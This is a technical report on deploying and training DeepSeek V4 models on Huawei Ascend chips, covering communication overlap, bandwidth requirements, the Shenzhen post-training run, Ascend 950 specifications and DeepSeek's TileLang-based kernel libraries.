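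Earlier software overlapped the dispatch step with the first round of multiplication and the combine step with the second. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that divides the work more finely by splitting the experts into small groups called waves. A chip starts computing the first wave as soon as that wave's tokens have arrived. Once the process is under way, the chip computes one wave while receiving tokens for the next and returning results from the previous one, all within a single kernel.

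Suppose, for illustration, that a layer takes 3 microseconds to send its tokens, 12 to compute and 6 to return the results. In strict order it takes 21 microseconds. With three equal waves, the schedule looks like this:

| Microseconds | Receiving tokens | Computing | Returning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Wave 1 | | |
| 1–5 | Waves 2 and 3 | Wave 1 | |
| 5–9 | | Wave 2 | Wave 1 |
| 9–13 | | Wave 3 | Wave 2 |
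| 13–15 | | | Wave 3 |

The layer now takes 15 microseconds. With more and smaller waves, the time would approach the 12 microseconds of computing.

DeepSeek reports that the method made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software without the fused kernel, and latency-sensitive work up to 1.96 times as fast. One latency-sensitive task is generating answers for reinforcement learning, where a few long answers keep running after the rest of the batch has finished. The chips then have little to compute, so network delays take up a larger share of the time. When communication takes no longer than computing, overlapping the two can at most double the speed, so 1.96 times is close to the limit.

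DeepSeek says it validated the method on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. But it gives only one set of speedups and does not say which Ascend chip it used or how many, so it is unclear whether Ascend gained as much as Nvidia. DeepSeek released only the CUDA version of the kernel, under the name MegaMoE.

Ascend users could use Huawei's code instead. *deepseek v4 flash tilelang and inductorAF*, a recipe on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode, shows how to speed up some of V4-Flash's small operations by compiling them. Compiling cut the time for one operation, which merges a layer's output into the data passed to the next layer, from 30 microseconds to 7.5.

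### The bandwidth condition

The V4 paper also gives a rule for how fast the network must be to carry all this traffic while the chips compute, so that it adds no time. Let C be a chip's arithmetic speed, B its network bandwidth, h the length of the list of numbers that represents a token (7,168 in V4-Pro) and d the inner width of an expert (3,072).

An expert has three matrices of h × d weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so the expert performs 6hd operations (FLOPs). The token travels to the expert as h one-byte FP8 numbers, and the result comes back as h two-byte BF16 numbers, for a total of 3h bytes. The network keeps up if 3h/B, the time for the traffic, is no longer than 6hd/C, the time for the arithmetic. Rearranged, this is

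C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d = 6,144 FLOPs per byte

A chip that performs 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 operations a second) therefore needs a bandwidth of 10^15/6,144 bytes a second, or about 163 gigabytes a second. More bandwidth than that brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip designers to aim for this balance. V4-Flash needs more bandwidth than V4-Pro on the same chip, 244 gigabytes a second, because its experts are narrower (its d is 2,048) and do less arithmetic for each byte they receive.

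By this rule, Ascend relies heavily on the SuperPoD's network to hide V4-Pro's traffic. Huawei rates its 1,024-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD at up to 1 EFLOPS in FP8, or roughly 1 PFLOP/s per chip, so each chip would need about 163 gigabytes a second. In Huawei's Pangu Ultra training run, which used an older generation of chips, each chip's link to other servers carried only 25 gigabytes a second, which would hide the traffic for about 0.15 PFLOP/s. In the 2025 tests of R1 on a 910C SuperPoD, tokens travelled at 54 gigabytes a second per die, or 108 per chip, which would be enough for about 0.66 PFLOP/s.

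These comparisons are rough. No chip reaches its peak speed in practice, and a chip running at 40% of 1 PFLOP/s would need only 65 gigabytes a second. But the rule leaves out the fixed delay before each message, which matters most when batches are small, and assumes tokens are spread evenly over the experts.

### Huawei's support and DeepSeek's shortage

Hours after V4's release, Huawei announced in a livestream that its entire SuperPoD line was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists both V4 models as running on Huawei's A2 and A3 systems, which use 910-series chips, and on the new Ascend 950.

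But the older A2 and A3 servers needed a different version of the model. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, one server of 950DT chips can run DeepSeek's original weights, while the A2 and A3 servers use weights converted to 8 bits, which take up about 300 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the originals. For the larger V4-Pro, a sample configuration in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* spreads the work over 32 devices and limits the context to 135,000 tokens, about a seventh of the model's maximum.

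Like Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads supported V4 at launch, with both models running the same day. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence adapted V4-Flash to more than eight chip architectures, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026).

According to *China’s DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model...* (Liu, 2026), DeepSeek warned customers that a lack of high-end computing power limited V4-Pro's capacity, and it expected the price to fall once Ascend 950 systems were in use at scale in the second half of the year. Liu identifies these systems as the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, while Chow and Chen describe them as systems with the cheaper 950PR chip. DeepSeek's English announcement does not mention Ascend or the shortage.

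This notice is some of the best evidence of DeepSeek's intentions, since a company has little reason to advertise that its best model is in short supply. DeepSeek evidently planned to expand V4-Pro's inference on Ascend, but in April there were not yet enough 950 systems. Huawei's launch-day support for the 950 was therefore of little immediate use to most customers. According to *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026), Huawei first showed a working 950 SuperPoD, with 1,024 chips, to the public at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July.

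DeepSeek apparently made at least one large price cut before the new systems arrived. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, a newsletter, reported that DeepSeek had cut V4-Pro's price to a quarter of the original two months before the 950DT debuted on Huawei Cloud. If so, DeepSeek must have paid for the cut some other way, such as through better software or lower margins.

### SemiAnalysis's findings in June

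On 9 June, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) wrote in their SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that DeepSeek had co-designed V4 "in part for Huawei Ascend inference". Co-design means developing a model and the hardware or software it runs on to suit each other.

The analysts also reported that Huawei chips had served part of DeepSeek's official developer service since launch day. This was a significant change from 2025, when Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek's models on Ascend as a separate service. They did not give the share of traffic, the type of chip or their source. Since 950 systems were scarce, DeepSeek was probably using older Ascend chips, a small number of 950s or both.

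The analysts examined a detailed timeline of V4-Flash producing output on 950DT chips, with the work split 16 ways. Huawei's software ran the shared expert entirely in parallel with the routed ones. It used a small general-purpose processor on the chip to plan the sparse attention calculation, which avoided a slow round trip to the server's CPU. The software was clearly well optimized, but the timeline covered only three decoding steps, far too few to test reliability. The analysts had not yet published a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200.

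Their launch-day results are more informative. Only Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN ran V4 well on the first day, whereas only CUDA had done so for V3 and R1. On AMD's MI355X, each user received one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers then raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, so the poor start was evidently due more to software than to the chip. Huawei's weeks of early access were therefore probably a large advantage. Nvidia managed without early access because two open-source serving programs supported V4 on its chips immediately. Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, had a bug that corrupted V4-Pro's output for more than a week.

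The evidence for co-design is suggestive but limited. V4 drops V3's rule that each token could use experts on at most four servers, and a SuperPoD's fast network makes such a rule unnecessary. But Nvidia's newer systems, which connect 72 GPUs by fast links, have the same advantage. V4's new attention method cuts the key-value cache for a million-token text to 10% of V3.2's, which helps on any chip.

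In DeepSeek's kernel, each chip fetches its tokens from the others, because notifying a chip about many small deliveries would be too slow. In Huawei's 2025 system, the sending chip instead wrote the data directly into the receiver's memory. DeepSeek probably took Ascend into account without designing V4 around it. China AI Dispatch went much further than SemiAnalysis, claiming that DeepSeek had built V4 for Huawei's chip.

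### A customer's experience in July

Yu's field study, published on 10 July, describes running V4-Flash on Ascend without Huawei's engineers. Its Ascend devices were all older 910s in one server, so it did not test the 950.

The server did two jobs. An 8-bit V4-Flash graded other models' answers, and a 16-bit version with an added vision component answered questions about images. Apart from patching the software, Yu had to give up several features that normally make inference faster:

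| Feature | Problem |
|---|---|
| Fused kernel for traffic between experts | Failed during the vision model's start-up checks |
| Splitting each token sequence across chips | Produced mismatched data when the input included images |
| Recording a series of operations so that the chip can replay them quickly | Risked failures with the vision model; marked as experimental for the text model |
| Predicting extra tokens in advance | Unreliable enough that the safest set-up left it off |

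The first two problems arose from the vision component, and vLLM's instructions for the ordinary V4-Flash enable sequence splitting. The hardware faults also occurred in the text-only job, so they are harder to attribute to the vision component. Kernels sometimes tried to access memory addresses outside the permitted range, and the error messages were too vague for Yu to find the cause.

The text-only job also slowed sharply under modest traffic. Total throughput peaked at about four simultaneous request streams. At six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed and dozens of requests were waiting. In Huawei's own R1 test, each chip handled 96 requests at once. The results are not directly comparable because the models and requests differed, and Yu describes the measurements as coarse. Still, the gap is so large that much of Ascend's best inference performance probably depended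 on expert tuning.

Yu did get both jobs to run correctly. The vision model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and matched or exceeded its reference results. Some of the problems may have been short-lived, because Yu used version 0.13 of the Ascend serving software and vLLM's instructions now use version 0.23. Huawei's claim of support is compatible with Yu's difficulties, because Huawei had made V4 work in certain configurations and customers who used other configurations had to fix the software themselves.

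### From inference to training

A network fast enough for V4's inference should also be fast enough for the traffic between experts during training. The backward pass does twice as much arithmetic in each expert, or 12hd operations. Even if all the gradients travelled as two-byte numbers, they would take up only 4h bytes, and the condition would become

C/B ≤ 12hd/4h = 3d = 9,216 FLOPs per byte

For V4-Pro, a 1 PFLOP/s chip would then need about 108 gigabytes a second, compared with 163 in the forward pass. But on a large cluster, summing the gradients across copies of the model would still depend on the slower links between SuperPoDs.

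The inference work helps most directly with generating answers during post-training. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that its chips played a part in V4's training, but gives no details. Huawei may have been referring to this answer generation. Huawei also offered sample code for fine-tuning V4 on its SuperPoDs, according to TrendForce.

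Pre-training needs many things that the inference work did not provide. For example, V4's backward pass uses kernels that give exactly the same result every time. In ordinary sparse attention, several cores add their gradients to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish, which changes the rounding. DeepSeek gave each core its own space and then added the results in a fixed order. If a run goes wrong, engineers can repeat the calculation and tell more easily whether the hardware or the model is at fault. DeepSeek has not reported testing these kernels on Ascend. DeepSeek would also need an efficient Ascend version of Muon, V4's main optimizer, which is harder to divide among chips because it has to work on whole gradient matrices.

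Reliability is the other gap. A pre-training run on 2,048 devices like Yu's would need 128 such servers to keep working together. Yu does not report how often the faults occurred, so there is no way to estimate how much time the run would lose to them.

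## Post-training V4 on Ascend in Shenzhen, June to August 2026

The best-documented training of a DeepSeek model on Ascend took place in Shenzhen, without DeepSeek's involvement. Three local institutions and Huawei took the V4 weights that DeepSeek had published in April and trained them further on 910C chips. The Shenzhen government announced the result in June, and *SLAI T-Rex*, a paper released on 22 July, describes the methods.

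### The announcement of 5 June

新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026) carries the text of the government's announcement. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data and Huawei worked with a local AI computing platform. They did "full-parameter" post-training on V4-Pro, adjusting all 1.6 trillion weights. Many developers who adapt a large model train only a small set of added weights, which takes far less memory. Feng reported that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips.

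The government's 1,000 chips may have been about 500 910Cs, if it counted each of the chip's two dies separately. *SLAI T-Rex* seems to count each die as an NPU. It describes servers with 16 NPUs, each with 64 gigabytes of memory, and a SuperPoD server holds eight 910Cs. In either case, the cluster was larger than one 384-chip SuperPoD.

DeepSeek is not among the participants, and there is no sign that it helped beyond publishing the weights. The announcement presents the work as that of a third party, but this can only mean independent of DeepSeek, because 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) reports that Huawei's technical services division took part. James called the team "Huawei-led", although the announcement puts the Loop Area Institute first and the paper comes from the institute's own training team.

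The government claimed an MFU above 30% and a 14% gain in the efficiency of key training kernels. It also called the results "industrial-grade" on every measure, without defining the term (金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026)). Four days later, 快科技 reported that the project had taken a month and that the team had trained V4-Pro for more than 1,500 steps, with a final speed of 27 seconds per step and an MFU of 34.9%.

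The announcement contains a misleading passage that contrasts running an existing model with training all of a model's weights from scratch, then concludes that Chinese chips can already handle training top models. The Shenzhen team's work fell between the two, because it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

### Where the time went

The researchers started with an open-source recipe for training on Ascend, which reached an MFU of 11.67%. They raised this to 34.22%, making training 2.93 times as fast. Huawei's engineers had reached 30.0% with Pangu Ultra MoE in 2025, so the result is good but not extraordinary. The researchers also used 1,000 chips, which are easier to keep busy than the 6,000 or so that Huawei used.

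To find out what was slowing training, the researchers recorded how long the chips spent on each kernel. Communication took 52.2% of that time, or about 41 of 78 seconds.

| Reason for communication | Share of communication time | Share of all kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data parallelism | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Expert parallelism | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |

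Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix across several chips. Each chip calculates part of the result, and the chips must combine these parts many times in every forward and backward pass. Data parallelism also requires summing gradients across copies of the model. Combining the partial results and summing the gradients together took almost half of the communication time.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into successive stages. Most of the time listed for it in the table was spent waiting, because of idle stages and uneven work between stages.

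Expert traffic was the smallest of the three main items. This is the most encouraging result for DeepSeek, which had worked hard to hide such traffic on its H800s. The researchers attribute this to the SuperPoD's fast network, and the finding agrees with the bandwidth rule in DeepSeek's V4 paper.

The profile also fits the speed that 快科技 reported in June. If the 78 seconds cover one training step, dividing by 2.93 gives 27 seconds. Even without any communication, the remaining kernels would have taken about 37 seconds, so the researchers also had to make the computing faster to reach 27.

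### Dividing the model differently

A device with 64 gigabytes of memory can hold only a small part of V4-Pro. The simplest way to make the model fit was to split its matrices four ways, but every split adds communication and leaves each device with smaller matrices, which it processes less efficiently. The researchers split the attention layers only two ways and kept each expert whole on one device, and the experts were already spread over many devices.

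They split the pipeline into eight stages and gave each stage several separate portions of the model, as Huawei had done for Pangu Ultra. They considered a version of DeepSeek's own two-stream schedule but, like Huawei's Pangu engineers, rejected it because it needed too much memory. The simpler schedule already used up to 54.6 of the 64 gigabytes on each device. DeepSeek's schedule also helps mainly by hiding expert traffic, which was not the main problem.

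Some of DeepSeek's most elaborate training software is therefore probably of little use on a 910C SuperPoD. DeepSeek would lose the benefit of that work but would not need to rebuild the software for Ascend.

The researchers removed another delay by changing the order of work inside each mixture-of-experts layer. Before the chips can send tokens to the experts, they have to stop and exchange counts of how many tokens each expert will receive. The shared expert's work does not depend on the router's choices, so the researchers moved it to run during this pause.

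### Keeping the optimizer's data in the servers' memory

The other large use of memory was the optimizer. The researchers used AdamW, a standard optimizer whose 32-bit master weights and running averages occupy about 19 terabytes for V4-Pro. That would fill 30% of the memory of 1,000 devices with 64 gigabytes each, although the chips use this data only briefly at the end of each step.

An existing solution is to keep the optimizer's data in the servers' CPU memory and copy it to the chips when they need it. The basic version makes the chips wait while the data travels in each direction. The researchers divided the data into chunks. While a chip updates one chunk of weights, the next chunk arrives and the previous one travels back, so most of the copying takes no extra time.

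The freed memory also makes the rest of the step faster. The forward pass produces intermediate results that are used again in the backward pass, and chips without room to store them have to recalculate them. With more free memory, the chips can store more of these results and process larger batches, which also reduces waiting in the pipeline.

### Rewriting the kernels

Sparse attention took about a quarter of kernel time excluding communication, more than the two largest kinds of matrix multiplication combined. Its backward kernel alone took 17%, and the chip's matrix units were in use for only about 15% of that time, compared with 95% during the experts' matrix multiplications.

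The backward kernel was slow because it spent most of its time moving data. For each token, it fetched the blocks of earlier text that the token had attended to and later wrote gradients back to them. Neighbouring tokens attend to almost exactly the same blocks, but the original kernel fetched them again for every token. The new version processes several neighbouring tokens together, fetches the blocks once for the whole group, and leaves out of each token's calculation any blocks that token did not attend to.

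The new kernel was 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast as the old one. Since the old one took 17% of the computing time, this saved only about 3% of the total. Sparse attention reduces arithmetic, but on the 910C its backward pass still took a lot of computing time after much tuning. Inference tests could not have revealed this because inference has no backward pass.

The researchers wrote this kernel partly with AuraKernel, an agent they built that uses a language model to rewrite Ascend kernels. It first uses a mathematical model of the chip to find an initial way to divide the data into pieces that fit the chip's small internal memories. Then it changes the code, compiles it, checks the results and measures the speed on a real chip. It keeps a change only if the kernel is still correct and at least 2% faster, and otherwise goes back to an earlier version. The rules forbid it to gain speed by moving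 work outside the timed part of the program.

AuraKernel also made 14 smaller kernels about twice as fast on average. The largest speedup, 11.9 times, was due as much to the poor quality of the original kernel as to the agent. Still, a shortage of good kernels and of people who can write them is one of Ascend's main weaknesses, and with an agent like this, moving a new DeepSeek architecture to Huawei's chips could take much less work.

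The larger savings came from combining small operations. The profiled step contained 206,503 compute kernels, many of which only copied data, changed its shape or converted it between 16- and 32-bit formats. The researchers replaced each of several long chains of these kernels with a single kernel that keeps intermediate results on the chip.

| Part of the model | Before, seconds per step | After | Speedup |
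|---|---|---|---|
| Expert activation function, forward | 1.48 | 0.17 | 8.9 times |
| Expert activation function, backward | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.3 times |
| Position encoding, forward | 1.42 | 0.61 | 2.3 times |
| Position encoding, backward | 1.60 | 0.45 | 3.5 times |
| V4's special connections between layers (three kernels) | 4.91 | 2.07 | 2.4 times |

These changes saved about 6.7 seconds per step, roughly a sixth of the original computing time and about five times the saving from the faster attention kernel. Most of the lost time was therefore due to ordinary, unfinished software rather than a basic limit of the chip. A laboratory that brings a new architecture to Ascend can expect similar problems and months of work to fix them, unless it has a lot of help.

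### How stable the training was

There is much less evidence on stability than on speed. For V4-Pro, it comes from 快科技, which reported that the team completed its 1,500 steps with no skipped steps and no NaNs (invalid values produced when a calculation goes wrong). Training software usually skips a step when the gradients contain NaNs, so their absence suggests that the arithmetic was sound.

At 27 seconds each, 1,500 steps take only about 11 hours. 快科技 also refers to several days of continuous training, so many of the steps may have been slower, or the team may have done more than one run. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Nvidia chips, one per 50,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have only about a 20% chance of a failure in 11 hours. An 11-hour run without a failure would therefore not show that Ascend is as reliable as Nvidia's hardware.

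In its section on long-term stability, *SLAI T-Rex* reports a run of the smaller V4-Flash instead. The researchers trained it for 800 steps on 128 NPUs in eight servers and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. The run finished with no skipped steps or NaNs. The loss fell steadily, then levelled off at about 0.079, and the gradients stayed within a normal range.

The paper does not report how many hours the run took, whether any chip failed or whether anyone had to restart the job. Each step covered 128 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run covered at most 840 million tokens. Judging by the speed of the V4-Pro run, it probably lasted only hours, which is far too short to test whether a cluster can run for weeks.

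The low loss is also less impressive than it looks, because V4-Flash had generated the 50,000 training examples itself and could already predict them fairly well, and because the run went through them about twice. The resulting model did worse than the original on two of the researchers' four tests. They blame errors in the generated examples, which is probably right, because a smaller and cleaner set improved all four scores on the same kind of hardware.

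With the cleaner examples and an earlier stage of training on specialist documents, V4-Flash's average score on tests of operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, rose from 60.5% to 71.8%. V4-Pro's rose from 70.2% to 77.3% when it had four attempts at each problem. V4-Flash's scores on general tests changed by less than two points in either direction. Serious errors in the backward pass would most likely have damaged the models, so these results are better evidence of correct training than the loss curve is.

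### Continued pre-training and pre-training from scratch

The researchers call the first stage of their post-training "continued pre-training". The model learns to predict the next token in documents, as in ordinary pre-training. For V4-Flash, the documents came mainly from a collection of about 100,000 items on operations research. The researchers mixed in mathematics, code and general English to preserve the model's other skills. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from worked examples of problems and answers.

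The name "continued pre-training" has probably caused some confusion about what Ascend has achieved. A step of continued pre-training uses the same kinds of calculation as a step of pre-training from scratch, so speed measurements carry over fairly well from one to the other. But continued pre-training starts from a model that has already been trained, and it is much shorter.

| | DeepSeek's pre-training of V4-Pro | The Shenzhen V4-Pro run |
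|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | DeepSeek's trained model |
| Tokens | 33 trillion | About 13 billion (estimate) |
| Duration | Probably weeks or months | About 11 hours at the final speed |
| Main optimizer | Muon | AdamW |
| Number format | Partly FP8 | 16-bit, with some 32-bit |

The estimate of 13 billion tokens assumes 1,024 sequences per step, as in the V4-Pro profile, and 8,192 tokens per sequence, as in the researchers' fine-tuning recipe. That is 0.04% of what DeepSeek used. The amount of new text was probably even smaller. 快科技 reported that the team produced 3,000 fine-tuning examples, which would fill only three steps, so the rest of the run must have used other documents or repeated the same examples.

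At this speed, the Shenzhen cluster would need more than three years to process 33 trillion tokens. Ten times as many chips could do it in about four months if they worked equally efficiently and rarely failed. The sequence length is a guess, so these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But the Shenzhen cluster would still be much too small to pre-train a model like V4-Pro, even at an MFU of 34%.

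The starting weights matter as much as the number of tokens. A trained model has already learned to produce stable values in its layers and to spread tokens over its experts. The loss jumped repeatedly during V4's pre-training, and DeepSeek had fixed this before the Shenzhen team started. A model with random weights would have to go through all of this on Ascend.

The researchers also made very small updates to the weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, peaked at one millionth in their recipe for continued pre-training of V4-Flash. DeepSeek's peak rate for V3 was about 220 times higher. A faulty calculation does less damage per step when updates are small, and a short run may end before the damage becomes visible.

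Two of the differences in the table involve FP8 training and Muon, which DeepSeek would probably want to use again. The Shenzhen work provides no evidence about how well either would run on Ascend.

The work also left out part of post-training. DeepSeek says its own post-training of V4 included reinforcement learning and a final stage that combined several specialist models into one. The Shenzhen team left reinforcement learning for later. It would be a harder test of the system because the chips have to generate answers as well as update the weights.

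### Outside doubts

Press coverage in June was cautious, and both Feng and James presented the result as the researchers' claim. No one outside the team seems to have published a detailed criticism of the paper or repeated the work.

The researchers released their prompt templates, training schedules and monitoring tools, but said they would release the optimized kernels separately. Until those kernels are released, another team with the same chips probably could not reach 34%.

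The speed figures are credible, even though Huawei and the Shenzhen government both had reasons to promote the result. The paper reports that the standard Ascend recipe was very slow, shows which kernels remained inefficient, and gives enough numbers for readers to check that they roughly agree. A log of chip failures and restarts from the V4-Pro run would make the paper much more useful for judging Ascend's readiness for pre-training.

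## Ascend 950 chips and DeepSeek's software for them, September to December 2026

The Shenzhen researchers trained V4-Pro mainly in 16-bit arithmetic on the 910C, which has no native FP8 support. Huawei's next chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, do support FP8 natively. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published versions of its main low-level software for the Ascend 950 series. By December it was serving V4.1-Flash to its own users on the 950DT.

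### How the 950 series differs from the 910C

The 950PR and 950DT share a processor design but have different memory, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, and gave it cheaper memory. The 950DT has faster memory for decode and training. In the table, one TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations a second.

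| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native FP8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peak speed | 800 TFLOPS (16-bit) | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8) | 1,000 TFLOPS (FP8) |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB (112 GB on the first card) | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s (1.4 TB/s on the first card) | 4 TB/s |
| Link speed | 784 GB/s | 2 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Main use | General | Reading prompts | Producing answers, training |
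| Availability | Main chip of 2025 | March 2026 | Planned for August 2026 on Huawei Cloud |

The 950 figures are Huawei's specifications, except for the first card's memory, which TrendForce's *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese press. The 910C's speed and memory come from Tom's Hardware. Its link speed is less certain because it comes from a repost of Architects' Tech Alliance's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Detailed Specs Comparison (2025‑2028 Roadmap)*.

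TrendForce reports that Huawei originally planned the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth. It introduced the 950PR on schedule on 21 March, on a card called the Atlas 350. In June, Huawei Cloud moved the 950DT up to August. DeepSeek's live figures show that the 950DT was in commercial use by 1 December, but large deliveries may only just have begun. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had ordered at least 160,000 950DTs for $2.56 billion, with deliveries starting in the fourth quarter at the earliest. DeepSeek wanted them mainly for inference and still relied mostly on Nvidia for training.

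The 950 series may not remain Huawei's best for long. In September, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had brought the next generation forward by several quarters.

### Which of the 2025 weaknesses the new chips address

Native FP8 removes one of the main obstacles to moving DeepSeek's training method to Ascend. The 950DT also supports MXFP8, which uses the same power-of-two scales (UE8M0) DeepSeek adopted with V3.1. DeepSeek could therefore keep much of the number handling it developed on Nvidia's chips and use less memory than in 16-bit training.

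A 950DT working in FP8 is at best 25% faster than a 910C working in 16 bits, whereas FP8 doubles the speed of an H800. The 950DT may not be faster at all, because 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, a commentator's analysis of DeepSeek's published charts, puts its FP8 peak at only 804 TFLOPS. Tech Buzz China estimates that a 950DT uses about a third as much energy as a 910C to generate a token.

The 950's faster links address the complaint about slow connections between chips. By the bandwidth rule in DeepSeek's V4 paper, a chip that performs 1,000 TFLOPS needs about 163 gigabytes a second to hide V4-Pro's expert traffic behind computation. Even if the 950's 2 terabytes a second is the total for both directions, each direction has about six times the bandwidth needed. But these links only join chips within one SuperPoD, so they do not speed up the exchange of gradients between SuperPoDs.

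The 950PR has too little memory bandwidth for most training. In the Shenzhen run, many of the chips' operations mostly just copied or converted data, so memory speed limited them. The 950DT could do this work about 25% faster than the 910C, while the 950PR would take at least twice as long as the 910C. Both 950 chips can also read memory in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when a kernel collects small, scattered pieces of data.

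None of these specifications concerns stability. Only long runs on many chips could establish how often a 950 fails.

### One design, several grades of chip

Huawei makes the 950 in several versions with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. Shan and Patel think some versions exist only for testing and the rest exist because only a fraction of the processors and memory stacks meet the full specification. Nvidia also grades its processors, but Huawei grades the memory as well and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors.

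The tested 950PR had 28 matrix cores, compared with 36 in the full design. At the same clock speed, 28 cores would reach about 780 TFLOPS in FP8. The 950DT figure of 804 TFLOPS may therefore be for a chip with a similar number of cores switched off.

Shan and Patel measured memory delays with a chain of reads in which each result gives the address of the next, so the chip cannot start any read early. A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 tasks running at once, 182 with 56 tasks, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core, so tasks beyond the first 56 probably had to wait for a free vector core. The cores also fell into two groups by delay, which matched the chip's two dies.

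The grades matter more for training than for inference. For inference, an operator can send weaker chips fewer requests, but a training cluster normally runs at the speed of its slowest chip. DeepSeek would need thousands of chips of the same grade to avoid wasting some of the better chips' speed.

### How TileLang works on Ascend

On 30 September, DeepSeek released an Ascend version of TileLang and five libraries. TileLang began at Peking University and builds on Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, according to 雷峰网. DeepSeek had already used TileLang to write most of the kernels for training V4.

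In TileLang, a programmer divides a large calculation into tiles, small blocks that fit in the chip's fast internal memory. Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and splits the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128. For each tile, a core loads a block of 128 by 64 numbers from the first matrix and one of 64 by 128 from the second, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. The tile is complete after 64 steps.

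The programmer specifies where each block is stored and how many loads should overlap with the arithmetic. The compiler generates the code that moves the data and synchronizes the cores. 雷峰网 reports that a matrix multiplication kernel that takes more than 500 lines in CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang.

To support a new chip, TileLang's developers add a back end that translates these instructions into the chip's own. The Ascend back end produces code in Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language for programming its chips. DeepSeek says this wrapper does not reduce hardware performance.

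Kernels still depend on the size of a chip's internal memory and its number of cores, so 雷峰网 goes too far in claiming that one set of code can run on every chip. In the example above, 28 cores would finish 1,008 tiles in 36 turns and leave only 16 tiles for the last turn, so 12 cores would be idle. A chip with 36 cores might need a different tile size. DeepSeek says only that its training kernels have "corresponding" versions on Ascend, and it published DeepGEMM and DeepEP for Ascend as separate projects. TileLang probably makes porting much faster, but engineers still have to tune the ported kernels.

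### The five libraries

DeepSeek's announcement, quoted by 龙 in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, briefly described each library. The right-hand column follows from how the backward pass works and is not DeepSeek's description.

| Library | What it does | What training would add |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Two more multiplications per layer, for the gradients |
| FlashMLA | Calculates sparse attention | A separate backward kernel |
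| DeepEP | Carries tokens to experts on other chips and returns the results | The same routes in reverse, carrying gradients |
| TileKernels | Performs element-by-element calculations and moves data | A backward version of most operations |
| DeepSelect | Filters data, for example to find the highest-scoring items in a list | Little, because the choice itself has no gradient |

DeepEP would need the least new work for training. Sending a token to several experts copies its data, and the backward pass adds up the gradients from those experts. This is nearly the same as combining the experts' results in the forward pass, so the existing code could do much of it.

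FlashMLA would need the most work to support training. Its published Ascend speeds (赵, *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, 2026) cover only prefill and decode, which are both forward calculations. Training also needs backward calculations, and in Shenzhen the backward kernel for sparse attention was one of the hardest to speed up.

The forward kernels are very fast for the hardware. FlashMLA reached 425 TFLOPS in prefill and 372 in decode on the Ascend 950. After an update in late November, DeepSeek reported these speeds as 98.5% and 86.1% of the chip's peak. Huawei's attention kernel for the 910C had reached 65.4% in 2025. The same DeepSeek update brought DeepEP to 90–95% of the links' physical limit when 8 to 32 chips exchanged data.

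Both FlashMLA results imply a peak of about 432 TFLOPS, less than half the chip's specified FP8 speed, so the attention kernels probably use 16-bit arithmetic. If so, the 950 performs 16-bit calculations at about half the speed of the 910C. The Shenzhen team's mostly 16-bit method could therefore run more slowly on the 950, and DeepSeek would have to keep most of the work in FP8 to benefit from the newer chip.

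### Huawei's contribution

东方财富网 reports that Huawei opened both the Ascend C programming interface and the chip's lower-level instructions for the TileLang work. DeepSeek could therefore write its own kernels for a new kind of attention, whereas a customer limited to Huawei's ready-made kernels would have to wait for Huawei to supply them.

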